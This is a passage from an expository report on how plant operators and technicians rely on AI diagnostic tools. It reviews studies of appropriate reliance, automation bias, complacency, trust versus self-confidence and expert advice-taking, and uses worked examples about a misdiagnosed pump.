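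- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the advice, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user keeps the first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

Someone who always copies the tool scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who ignores it scores the opposite.

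Suppose the tool is right on 850 of 1,000 faults, and the distrustful expert in the table gives a right first answer on 660 of those 850 and on 115 of the 150 where the tool is wrong. To finish with the accuracy in the table, the expert has to adopt the tool's advice in 20 of the 190 cases where it would have helped, and keep 105 of the 115 right answers when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is then about 11% and relative self-reliance about 91%. The value of 0.80 for a suggested someone who usually accepts good advice, but with these first answers, the expert hardly ever accepts it when their own answer is wrong.

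Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The tool was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw plain advice had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%, so they mostly kept their first answers. Those answers were poor, because people do barely better than chance on this task. The task is also very different from that of a technician judging a familiar pump.

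The researchers also give a condition for the person and tool together to outperform both the person alone and the tool alone. The person must gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. This is the break-even condition applied only to disagreements, and it compares the pair only with the tool. The hotel-review participants who saw plain advice did better than the tool, which was right 50% of the time, but they were right 53.9% of the time with advice and 55.5% without it. A plant that wants to know whether a tool helps should therefore also test its operators working alone.

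Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that recording a first answer can change how people respond to advice. People who have already worked on a problem are better prepared to judge advice, but they may also cling to their own answer. In a control room, operators often see the AI's diagnosis along with the alarms, without first committing to an answer. Two-step experiments may therefore overestimate how often operators would catch wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used a two-step procedure, and 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, so there is little evidence on how professionals would score.

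### How much is too much

The simplest definition treats accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found this definition in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Another 10 used the definition of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts over-reliance only when the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a trainee suspects the bearing, reads "bearing fault" in the tool's output and orders a new bearing, but the real fault is a misaligned shaft. This is over-reliance under the simplest definition but not under Schemmer and colleagues', because the trainee's diagnosis was already wrong before the advice.

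Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by its outcome. Suppose two pumps have the same vibration, the same maintenance history and the same message on the screen, but one has a failing bearing and the other has a fault that no available reading reveals. A technician who orders a bearing for each has behaved identically both times, yet the simplest definition counts one order as appropriate reliance and the other as excessive. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the tool could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

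On this view, appropriate reliance means following whichever source is more likely to be right on the available evidence. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one could have seen that it was wrong. The technician with the misaligned pump could have seen this by reading the maintenance log and the vibration spectrum. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was right and better than one's own judgement.

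The novice in the table loses 13.5 points of accuracy by accepting wrong advice and 4.25 by rejecting right advice, so she seems mainly to over-rely on the tool. Yet she would gain 2.75 points by following it every time. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments and resolve it by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the gap in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling the novice how accurate the tool is might reduce her reliance loss, but she would need better evidence, or more skill or effort in using that evidence, to reduce her discrimination loss.

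Three difficult cases show where the definitions differ.

Suppose a novice always copies a tool that is more accurate than she is. By the simplest definition, she over-relies every time the tool is wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues' measure gives her the lowest possible relative self-reliance. Fok and Weld would approve of her copying. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, so accepting the AI's advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Their argument is the better one if the novice has only the tool's message to go on. But if she has also read in the log that a crew replaced the motor, and her training covered what that can do to a shaft, then copying the tool's diagnosis of a bearing fault is over-reliance.

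An expert can follow correct advice for a bad reason. Suppose the tool correctly reports misalignment and the expert accepts it because he blames the motor crew for everything. Every measure based on outcomes counts this as a success, but he will accept the same message just as readily when the crew has done its job properly. Whether reliance is appropriate therefore depends partly on the reason for the decision, which researchers can observe only by recording what people looked at or by testing them on cases where the bad reason leads to the wrong decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of moral advice, cites earlier work showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely, so a bad habit could go unnoticed for a long time while the advice is right.

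When a tool fails on rare, dangerous faults, an operator who distrusts it can be much safer than one who copies it, even if less accurate overall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 faults, 990 are common and 10 are rare and dangerous. The tool is right on 850 of the common faults and none of the rare ones, so an operator who copies it is right 85% of the time. A more suspicious operator wrongly rejects the tool's correct advice on 100 common faults, corrects none of its errors on the other common faults, and catches 8 of the 10 rare ones. This operator is right 75.8% of the time. If a mistake on a common fault does one unit of harm and a mistake on a rare one does 100, the copier's mistakes do 1,140 units of harm and the suspicious operator's do 440.

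Guo and colleagues measure payoffs instead of counting errors, and *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) weights unchecked use of advice by how severe the consequences are. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as a worse error than under-reliance in health care, where caution is usually safe. Caution is less reliably safe in a plant, where shutdowns and restarts also carry risks.

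An operator can also rely on the tool more for some faults than for others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions, and Fok and Weld describe photographers who use automatic exposure but override it in snow. Similarly, an operator could accept the tool's bearing diagnoses and check all the others. But the operator may not recognize a rare fault as rare, because if the right diagnosis is missing from the classifier's list, the screen will show the name of a common fault.

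### Is a novice right to copy?

The case for copying is stronger than it may sound. It has four premises:

1. A novice should follow whichever source is most likely to give the right diagnosis.
2. The tool is right more often than she is.
3. She cannot tell the cases in which it is wrong from those in which it is right.
4. She has no better option, such as checking the advice or asking a colleague.

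If all four are true, she should accept every diagnosis. Suppose she is right half the time on her own, the tool is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the tool is right in 42.5% of cases, and only the novice is right in 7.5%, so her disagreement with the tool is a poor reason to override it. If she used her own diagnosis instead in a random tenth of cases, her accuracy would fall from 85% to 81.5%. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument and traces it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who wrote about deferring to human authorities. On this argument, weighing one's own opinion against that of a more reliable source lowers accuracy.

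The premises are harder to establish in a plant than in theory. The second premise requires evidence of the tool's accuracy on the plant's own equipment, and ControlRooms and Emerson published no rate of wrong diagnoses when they launched their products. Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this kind of deference.

The third premise is too sweeping, even for a beginner. Lange instead proposes deferring by default except when the question lies outside the domain in which the tool has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the tool probably didn't consider. A novice may struggle to recognise the first exception. But if she knows that the classifier analyses only vibration, she can work out that it has no information about the new motor. This takes much less skill than reading a vibration spectrum.

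The fourth premise fails whenever the novice has time to check the tool's advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* gives its simulated users three choices: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and do the extra work of verifying it. Suppose the novice's check would find and correct half the mistakes of a tool that is right 85% of the time, without leading her to reject any right advice. It would then correct 7.5% of all diagnoses, and would be worth doing whenever a wrong diagnosis costs the plant more than about 13 times as much as the check. Half an hour with the log and a colleague meets that condition for a pump that takes a crew an afternoon to repair. In an alarm flood, the check might cost the plant far more, and copying the tool's answer would again be her best option.

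Rare faults raise a different objection. The first premise treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a good track record reveals little about rare faults. In the example of 1,000 faults, getting all ten rare ones right would raise the tool's score by only one percentage point. When a wrong diagnosis could be disastrous, this gives the novice a reason to call someone more experienced or put the equipment in a safe state. It doesn't give her a reason to trust herself instead, since she is probably even worse at rare faults than the tool.

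Another objection to copying the tool is that the operator is responsible for the decision and can't meet that responsibility by repeating what the screen shows. Lange adds that human control is practically useful because someone has to notice when the tool is outside its domain or has missed evidence. A defender of copying can reply that responsible people often act on specialists' findings they can't check, as a technician does with a laboratory's oil analysis. This reply is a convincing defense of the novice's own conduct. But a plant can't count on her as a safeguard, because a person who always copies the tool makes exactly the same mistakes. Managers who put a beginner in that position bear much of the responsibility for the consequences.

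The objection from learning is that a novice who copies the AI may never become as accurate as an expert if she doesn't practise diagnosing. Copying makes her right 85% of the time, while the expert in the table reaches 91.45%. The novice in the table, who sometimes trusts her own judgement, is right only 82.25% of the time, so practising on live faults lowers accuracy in the meantime. On these figures, practice is 2.75 points less accurate than copying now and could lead to diagnoses that are 6.45 points more accurate later, though nothing guarantees that the novice will reach the expert's level.

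Much of this conflict disappears if the novice writes down her own diagnosis first and then acts on the tool's. Her actions stay as accurate as the tool's advice, and each disagreement gives her something to investigate. But unless someone tells her afterwards what the root cause was, she will learn the tool's mistakes along with everything else.

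## Automation bias and complacency

A novice who cannot check an advisory tool may do best to copy it. It is more worrying when people who could check the tool, and are instructed to, use its output in place of seeking and weighing the evidence themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. Complacency, a related problem, means checking a tool less often than its reliability warrants.

### Two errors and what resembles them

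Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as ordering a bearing for a pump that is actually misaligned. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as when a technician ignores a pump that gets louder every day because the classifier shows "normal". Commission errors leave a record, such as a work order for the wrong part, but an omission error may go unnoticed until the machine fails.

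Complacency is a habit, so it can last for months without causing an error if the tool happens to be right. Researchers distinguish it from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link errors from wrong advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency. Under the wider definition of automation bias, it can cause both kinds of error.

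Researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough before they can say that someone checks too little. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses the readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis as its standard, then calculates the share of them that participants opened.

A technician can also accept the wrong diagnosis of the pump for reasons other than automation bias and complacency. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on a later estimate. If the tool predicts that the bearing will last four weeks, a technician who studies the evidence may still settle on a figure too close to four, and a colleague's guess could have the same effect. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for an existing belief, whatever its source. A technician who habitually blames bearings will look for wear and explain away the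 new motor, with or without a tool. Someone who lacks knowledge may study the vibration spectrum carefully without knowing what a peak at twice the rotation speed means, and would be helped by training but not by paying more attention.

These causes can overlap, since a tool's message can act as an anchor and also prompt a search for confirming evidence. Lack of knowledge is the easiest cause to rule out. Experimenters can give the same fault to similar people without the tool, and if most of them diagnose it correctly, lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the mistakes of those who had the tool.

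### Attention under load

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and explained most of the findings by where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

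A control-room operator might have to answer the phone, direct a crew in the field and adjust a valve. The tool appears to have the diagnosis covered, so the operator attends to the work that nobody else is doing. Usually the tool is right and the neglect does no harm, which strengthens the habit. When the tool is wrong, the evidence against it is on a screen that the operator has stopped reading. An operator can make this error without being lazy or gullible, because each step is a fairly sensible use of limited attention.

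People can also look at the right information without paying attention to it. Manzey and colleagues found signs of this in two experiments with engineering students, who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In the first, 56 students spent four and a half hours learning to diagnose the system's faults and passed a test on them. The next day they dealt with a series of faults while recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to a connection check. Fourteen worked without a diagnostic tool. The other 42 had one that named each fault, and the researchers warned them that it was not perfect and told them to check it.

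The tool diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without a tool, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so lack of knowledge explains little of the difference. On the other faults, students with the tool were right almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those working alone.

Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers could see what everyone had opened. Seven of the 18 who followed the tool's wrong diagnosis had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the tool and sent the wrong repair order anyway. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the tool was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

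The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not fully checked it. Of the five who had fully checked it, four could not correctly report what they had looked at, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. The fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the tool anyway and could give no clear reason.

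Five people are too few to show how often each of these things happens. The three who misremembered the flow erred in the direction of the tool's diagnosis, so they may have seen what they expected to see, which is hard to distinguish from confirmation bias. The experiments support the idea that attention matters, but they don't test the theory's claims about load, because the researchers did not compare busy students with less busy ones.

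Students checked less when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but 91.1% for faults that they could confirm only by also intervening in the system and watching the result. Students whose tool carried out the repair itself were the most likely to skip these interventions. A technician might similarly open the maintenance log but not stop the pump to measure its alignment.

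### Ung's students with a tool that was right

Ung tested the same problem in two experiments on a simulated chemical plant. Both measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researchers paused the simulator three times, during normal operation, during the alarm flood and after the student had acted. Each time, they blanked the screens and handed the student six printed questions, four about the plant's current state, one about what that state meant and one about what would come next.

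In the first experiment, the tool was always right. Each of the 20 students handled two faults, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, their overall awareness was higher, and they were better at anticipating the plant's next state on the difficult fault (a shift in the ratio between gases A and C) but not on the easy one (the loss of gas A). That finding depends on a single question. Workload was higher on the difficult fault, and the tool did not significantly change it, although Ung writes in the thesis abstract that the tool reduced it.

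Ung's results and discussion contradict each other on whether the tool improved students' awareness after they had dealt with the difficult fault. The results text gives 73.33% with the tool and 88.33% without it, a statistically significant difference, but Ung writes in the discussion that the tool increased awareness at that point. The percentages look sound, since they match 44 and 53 correct answers out of 60, from ten students answering six questions each. The labels for the two conditions may have been swapped. If they weren't, students who received a correct diagnosis ended up knowing less about the plant than students who had to find the fault themselves, which would fit the theory that a tool draws attention away from the process. The result can't support either conclusion until someone checks the data.

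Eye-tracking glasses showed that students with the tool spent a smaller share of their time looking at the alarm list and a larger share looking at the plant's main performance indicators, though technical problems left only 25 of 40 recordings usable. Ung considers this shift beneficial because a long alarm list can overwhelm people. That is reasonable when the tool's diagnosis is right, but when it is wrong, the alarm list is one place where a student could discover the error. The second experiment did not track eye movements.

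### Ung's students with a tool that was wrong

In the second experiment, the researchers warned all 20 students that the AI could make mistakes. Each student then received one right and one wrong diagnosis. The AI named a fault, and the student had to work out what to do about it.

| Outcome | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to act, difficult fault | 64.3 s | 141.4 s |
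| Mean time to act, easy fault | 67.9 s | 173.8 s |
| Students who took the right action | 11 of 20 (calculated) | 3 of 20 |
| Mean workload score, out of 100 | 63.78 | 68.20 |

Students took more than twice as long to act when the diagnosis was wrong. Ung tested these differences as if the same students had met each fault under both conditions, but each student met each fault only once, so the comparisons are between two groups of ten. The differences are large enough that a more suitable test would probably detect them too.

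Ung interprets the delay as hesitation. If so, many of the students may have noticed that something didn't fit and looked for an explanation without finding one, rather than simply copying the screen. That would be closer to a lack of knowledge than to automation bias. Some of the delay may also come from the actions required. For the loss of gas A, a student could pass just by saying aloud that the feed was gone, which is quicker than finding a valve to adjust.

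Situation awareness was lower with a wrong diagnosis at all three levels, both during the flood and after the student had acted. It makes sense that a student who believed the wrong diagnosis would misjudge what the plant was doing and what it would do next. The lower scores on questions about the plant's current state are more informative, because the screens showed the same alarms and readings either way. They suggest that the diagnosis changed what students paid attention to. The scores after the action are weaker evidence, since a wrong action leaves the plant in a different state from a right one.

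Students also reported less trust in the tool after a wrong diagnosis. They said they were less willing to rely on it, though this difference was borderline (the reported F statistic is 4.28, and the 5% threshold is 4.38 for the degrees of freedom given). Ung sees a disconnect between what students said about the tool and how they used it. But they filled in the questionnaire at the end of each emergency, after making their decision, so a student could without contradiction have trusted the tool, acted on its diagnosis, and then rated it lower when the alarms continued.

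### What the 85% measures

When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, 17 of 20 students (85%) took the wrong corrective action. The thesis claims that these students followed the AI's diagnosis, but the experiment didn't measure this. The researchers recorded each student's corrective action and marked it right or wrong.

Students could fail by believing the tool and acting on its diagnosis. They could also fail without following its advice, either by settling on a different wrong diagnosis or by finding the true fault and then choosing the wrong remedy.

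The odds ratio shows how much this matters. Ung reports that the odds of passing were 6.93 times as high with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one, and shows the counts only in a bar chart. With a wrong diagnosis, 3 students passed and 17 failed, so the odds were 3/17. If x of the 20 students passed with a right diagnosis:

x / (20 − x) = 6.93 × 3/17 ≈ 1.22

This gives x = 11, and the exact ratio for 11 passes and 9 fails is (11 × 17) / (9 × 3) = 6.93. So nine of the 20 students (45%) took the wrong action even when the tool had correctly identified the fault. Wrong advice can't explain those failures. The students had watched a training video with examples of faults, but many evidently did not know how to correct the one they faced.

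The difference between the two conditions is a fairer estimate of the damage. Eight more students, or 40% of the group, failed with a wrong diagnosis than with a right one. That is still a large effect, and some of the other nine may also have followed the wrong diagnosis. But the experiment had no condition without a tool, so it can't show whether a wrong diagnosis is worse than none. The first experiment included such a condition, but Ung does not report how many students took the right action in it. The life-support experiment is better evidence for automation bias because its unaided group shows that the students could have found the fault.

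Ung also proposes that operators can miss the tool's failure in an emergency because stabilising the plant leaves them little attention for checking the tool. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account and is plausible for an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven. It remains a hypothesis, though, because the students' workload was high whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and the study didn't test them in calm conditions. A study of students also can't show whether experienced operators would be less affected.

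### Getting used to a tool

Ung's students had never used the tool before, whereas an operator may work with one for years. The second life-support experiment tested how a tool's track record changes people's behaviour. The tool failed on the first fault for half of the 88 students. Every student then saw it give either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers wanted to study.

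Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the tool fail followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses students saw beforehand made no significant difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and five did so after 20.

Trust and checking also changed at different speeds. In the groups that worked for longer, a single early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the tool, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not slip as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. Surveys of operators' trust could therefore mislead a plant about how carefully they check. These effects developed over two hours in a laboratory, and Manzey and colleagues point out that they would take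 months or years to develop in real work.

People check automated advice much less when every check takes them away from another task. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 university students acted as drone operators. They had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while looking for people in photographs, and they could see only one task at a time. An automated aid told them whether the photographs contained a threat. The aid was right on 80 of 100 trials, and the students had to infer its accuracy from feedback after each trial.

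Students acted on 29% of the aid's alerts without looking at the photographs in the first 25 trials, and on 54% in the last 25. The share of "safe" messages that they accepted unchecked rose from 44% to 65%. Most students ended up near one extreme or the other. The number who followed more than 90% of alerts unchecked grew from 4 to about 16, and about 15 did so for fewer than 10%.

Schuler and Yang conclude that most people eventually follow an aid or discard it, but only the shift towards following is well supported. The number of students at the low extreme did not change significantly during the experiment. A score at that extreme also doesn't show that a student discarded the aid, because a student who looked at the photographs after every alert and then acted on it would score zero for unchecked following. Some of these 15 students may have been the most careful users in the study.

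It is also unclear whether the students who checked less were complacent. Their scores for spotting threats stayed about the same, while their joystick scores rose from 156 to 202. They had learned that they could check less, and they would have seen from the feedback after every trial if they were wrong. Plant operators also have to divide their attention but seldom get such feedback, so they can come to check less without learning whether it is safe.

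### When a tool gets worse

Even an operator who has correctly learned how far to trust a tool can end up trusting it too much if its accuracy falls. A classifier trained on vibration from old motors may become less accurate when the plant buys new ones or a sensor drifts, and the percentages on the screen may look the same as before.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an automated aid's accuracy has to fall before people notice. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with such an aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first worked with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. They then judged another 100 screens while the aid's accuracy either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They checked each of its verdicts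 and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

From these reports, the researchers estimated the drop at which half of the participants would have pressed the button. After 40 screens it was about 10 points for both aids. After 100 screens it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%, so the better aid had to deteriorate more before people pressed the button. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability makes people treat later mistakes as bad luck.

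The lower figure for the weaker aid partly reflects a greater tendency to report declines, whether or not they had happened. In the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in that aid within 100 screens even if there had been none, compared with about 9% for the better aid. People who started with the 90% aid made fewer false reports but were slower to report a small, real decline.

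Small declines in an aid's accuracy are hard to detect, even for a perfect observer. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10 mistakes in 100 verdicts, but chance alone often raises or lowers the count by three. If accuracy falls to 85%, the average rises by only five mistakes.

Unlike operators, the participants also knew that the aid might deteriorate, had to watch for this as part of their task, and could verify each verdict by looking at the screen. A technician who receives two diagnoses a week would need almost a year to see 100, and could use each one to judge the aid's reliability only if someone later established the root cause.

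## Experience, knowledge and self-confidence

Most participants in the automation-bias experiments were students who had only just learned the task, so they differed little in experience. In a plant, the operator who reads "bearing fault, 85%" may have done the job for two months or for twenty years. They may understand vibration well or hardly at all, and they may misjudge their own ability. Researchers can use "expertise" to mean experience, knowledge or self-confidence.

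Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, review earlier research on how experts take advice, in which definitions of an expert vary widely. One team identified experts with a quiz about baseball, another recruited people who worked on national security for the US government, and a third counted how often other scientists had cited a person's papers. Allen and Choudhury counted years of work in information technology. Because a quiz measures knowledge while years of work measure experience, the same person could be an expert in one study and a beginner in another.

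### Three technicians and one pump

Suppose three technicians see the wrong message about the misaligned pump. The first has looked after these pumps for twenty years and changed dozens of bearings, but never learned to read a vibration spectrum. The second finished an engineering course two months ago and knows that strong vibration at twice the rotation speed points to the coupling, but has never stood next to a misaligned machine. The third has five years of experience and average knowledge, and is certain of being the best diagnostician on the shift.

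The veteran has the most experience but may be the most likely to accept this message, because it names a fault they have met many times. The graduate could tell from the spectrum alone that the diagnosis is wrong, but may assume that the tool accounts for something their course left out. The confident technician will accept the diagnosis if they already suspected the bearing. If they suspected a loose mounting, they will reject the tool's wrong diagnosis but still not fix the pump, because their own diagnosis is wrong too.

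If the plant used length of service to decide who may use the tool unsupervised, it would choose the veteran, who can't read the spectrum that contradicts the message.

### Nine practitioners and forty questions

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared practitioners' self-reported experience with their scores on a test of maintenance knowledge. The researchers had built the test for language models and gave 40 of its questions to nine engineering practitioners to see how hard it was. Each question listed the conditions that had triggered a monitoring rule on a piece of building equipment, usually an air handling unit, and offered four explanations. The practitioners described their experience before starting, then worked alone and could not look anything up.

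| Self-reported experience | Equipment named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic familiarity | None | 67.5% |
| Some experience | Chillers, air handling units | 55.0% |
| Some experience | None | 55.0% |
| Some experience | Chillers, heating and ventilation, pumps, boilers | 47.5% |
| Some experience | Instruments, valves, engines, compressors, pumps, boilers | 42.5% |
| Basic familiarity | Chillers, cold-store compressor, blast freezers | 40.0% |
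| Basic familiarity | Pumps, compressors, filters, generators | 37.5% |
| Some experience | General engineering | 35.0% |
| Some experience | Chillers | 25.0% |

The panel's average score was 45.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best scorer claimed only basic familiarity, while the worst claimed experience with chillers but did no better than guessing. On the five pump questions, the panel was right 37.8% of the time.

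De Silva and colleagues conclude that working experience does not predict accuracy on these questions, but nine people are too few to support that. The six who reported some experience averaged 43.3% and the three with basic familiarity 48.3%, but without the best scorer the second figure falls to 38.8%, below the first. It is safer to conclude that, in this group, self-descriptions were a poor guide to scores. The descriptions also mix experience with confidence, since "some experience" could mean two years or twenty, and a modest person may tick "basic familiarity" where a confident one would not.

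The answer key raises another doubt. On 12 of the 40 questions, nobody on the panel chose the official answer, although the engineers who wrote the rules had rated all 12 as entry-level. Nine people guessing at random would all miss a four-option question about 7.5% of the time, or about three questions in 40. So on many of the 12, something must have drawn people towards other answers. They may have shared a misconception, or the key may reflect the habits of the engineers who wrote it, since one official answer is the vague "Larger AHU problem" (an AHU is an air handling unit). No certified specialist took the test, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

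The 29 language models averaged 56.0% on the same 40 questions, and seven of them beat the best person on the panel. When two sources disagree, the one that is right more often overall is also right more often in those cases. An average panel member who overrode an average model at every disagreement would therefore have scored lower than by accepting the model's answers.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

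People decide whether to override a tool based on how capable they believe they are, and the panel's scores show that this belief can be far from accurate. The classic evidence on how it affects the use of automation comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with the simulation, and Lee and Neville Moray published the work in papers of 1992 and 1994. Participants ran the plant and could use its three automatic controllers or replace them with manual control. The researchers introduced faults, and participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

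Lee and Moray found that people generally use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take manual control when the opposite is true. In a simplified form, a person uses the automatic controller when

T − S + b > 0

where T is trust, S is self-confidence and b is that person's general leaning towards automation (positive) or manual control (negative). Suppose two people have no such leaning and both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10. The one with a self-confidence of 5 leaves the controller on, and the one with a self-confidence of 9 switches it off. A survey that asked them only about trust would find no difference between them.

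Lee's full model tracks trust and self-confidence over time, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. That is a very good fit for a model of human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence don't explain all of it. The model includes a separate bias for each person, and models of this type also use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, so habit will explain part of the result. A third experiment found the same relation with different faults, and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

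Two other findings are relevant to diagnosis. A fault in the plant affected trust over several later trials, so operators can still distrust a tool after it has started working properly again. People also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so some distrust is useful if it leads them to check the tool rather than switch it off.

The "operators" in these experiments were running a simulation, and other work suggests caution about the detailed findings. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated a related pasteuriser experiment with undergraduates. The original experiment had concluded that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and last on predictability, but in the repeat, dependability best predicted overall trust. The repeat did not test the relation between trust and self-confidence, but it shows that findings from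 this simulator can change with the participants. In aviation, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, say it is still unclear how closely the trust people report matches their use of automation.

An operator controlling a valve must choose between manual and automatic control, and comparing trust in the controller with self-confidence is a sensible way to choose. Diagnostic advice doesn't force this choice, because the operator can consider it alongside their own judgment. Suppose an expert working alone diagnoses 90% of faults correctly, the tool is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert's higher self-confidence is justified, but in 8.5% of all cases the tool is right and the expert is wrong. An expert who stops reading the tool's messages loses the chance to catch these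 errors with its help.

Lee and Moray's relation may still describe what people do with advice. Simkute's University of Edinburgh thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, describes domain experts who either over-rely on AI systems or refuse them, as people would if they treated an adviser as something to switch on or off. The relation also implies that under-reliance, or rejecting advice that was right and better than one's own judgement, can come from trusting the tool too little or from overestimating one's own ability. A record of the tool's accuracy can correct only the lack of trust.

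### Why experienced people turn down good advice

Allen and Choudhury report the closest thing to field evidence on technicians, an experiment that a large Indian technology company ran on its own staff. The 154 volunteers worked in IT support and had up to 15 years of experience. They spent about a quarter of their day on "tickets", requests to fix a problem such as a faulty login. The company has more than 7,000 sets of written instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with past tickets and listed the instructions most likely to solve it. Its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the staff this.

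Each person had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and, in most cases, the same four with the tool, in random order. Overall, staff resolved about as many tickets with the tool as without it, but the effect varied with experience. People with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool, the most experienced did about the same either way, and the least experienced did worse with it.

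Allen and Choudhury found in log files that both the newest and the longest-serving staff tended to ignore a tool's correct suggestions. Beginners therefore do not always copy advice, and these newcomers seem to have lacked the ability to assess and use it. In interviews, the veterans said that they knew the company's systems better than the tool did and felt more accountable for anything that went wrong if they accepted its advice. Allen and Choudhury conclude that the veterans were the best placed to correct the tool but lost the benefit because they were averse to using it.

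The evidence for the curve is stronger than the evidence for its causes. Senior staff received harder tickets, but the same curve appeared among middle-level employees alone, who all drew tickets from the same pool. The accountability explanation rests partly on what people said afterwards, and experience was not randomly assigned. The task is fairly close to a maintenance technician's, since it involves matching symptoms to a known remedy, but a wrong fix on a server rarely injures anyone. People may feel more accountable where the stakes are higher.

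Other studies in Allen and Choudhury's review had similar results. People who knew more about baseball made less use of a helpful decision rule and made worse judgments as a result. The national-security professionals discounted advice heavily whether it came from an algorithm or another person, and their forecasts suffered, so at least some expert resistance is to advice in general. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. Experts have more reasons of their own, so the imbalance is greater for them. For example, a veteran pump technician may remember thirty failed bearings in detail, while a classifier gives only a label and a number.

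These are mostly cases of excessive self-confidence under Lee and Moray's relation. Accountability, by contrast, can lead a technician to reject a tool they think is probably right, because a mistake made on the tool's advice will be harder to defend to a supervisor than a mistake of their own. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the plant assigns blame.

### What the veteran knows and the sensors do not

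An expert's best justification for overriding a tool is having information the tool lacks, such as a grinding noise, the smell of hot oil, or the memory that a crew changed the motor ten days ago. The tool's good record does not show that the expert is wrong in such a case, because that record comes from diagnoses made without such information.

A short calculation shows how strong the information has to be. If the tool's 85% is accurate, the odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, that the bearing is at fault. To take account of a new clue, the technician divides these odds by

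L = (how often the clue occurs with other faults) / (how often it occurs with bearing faults)

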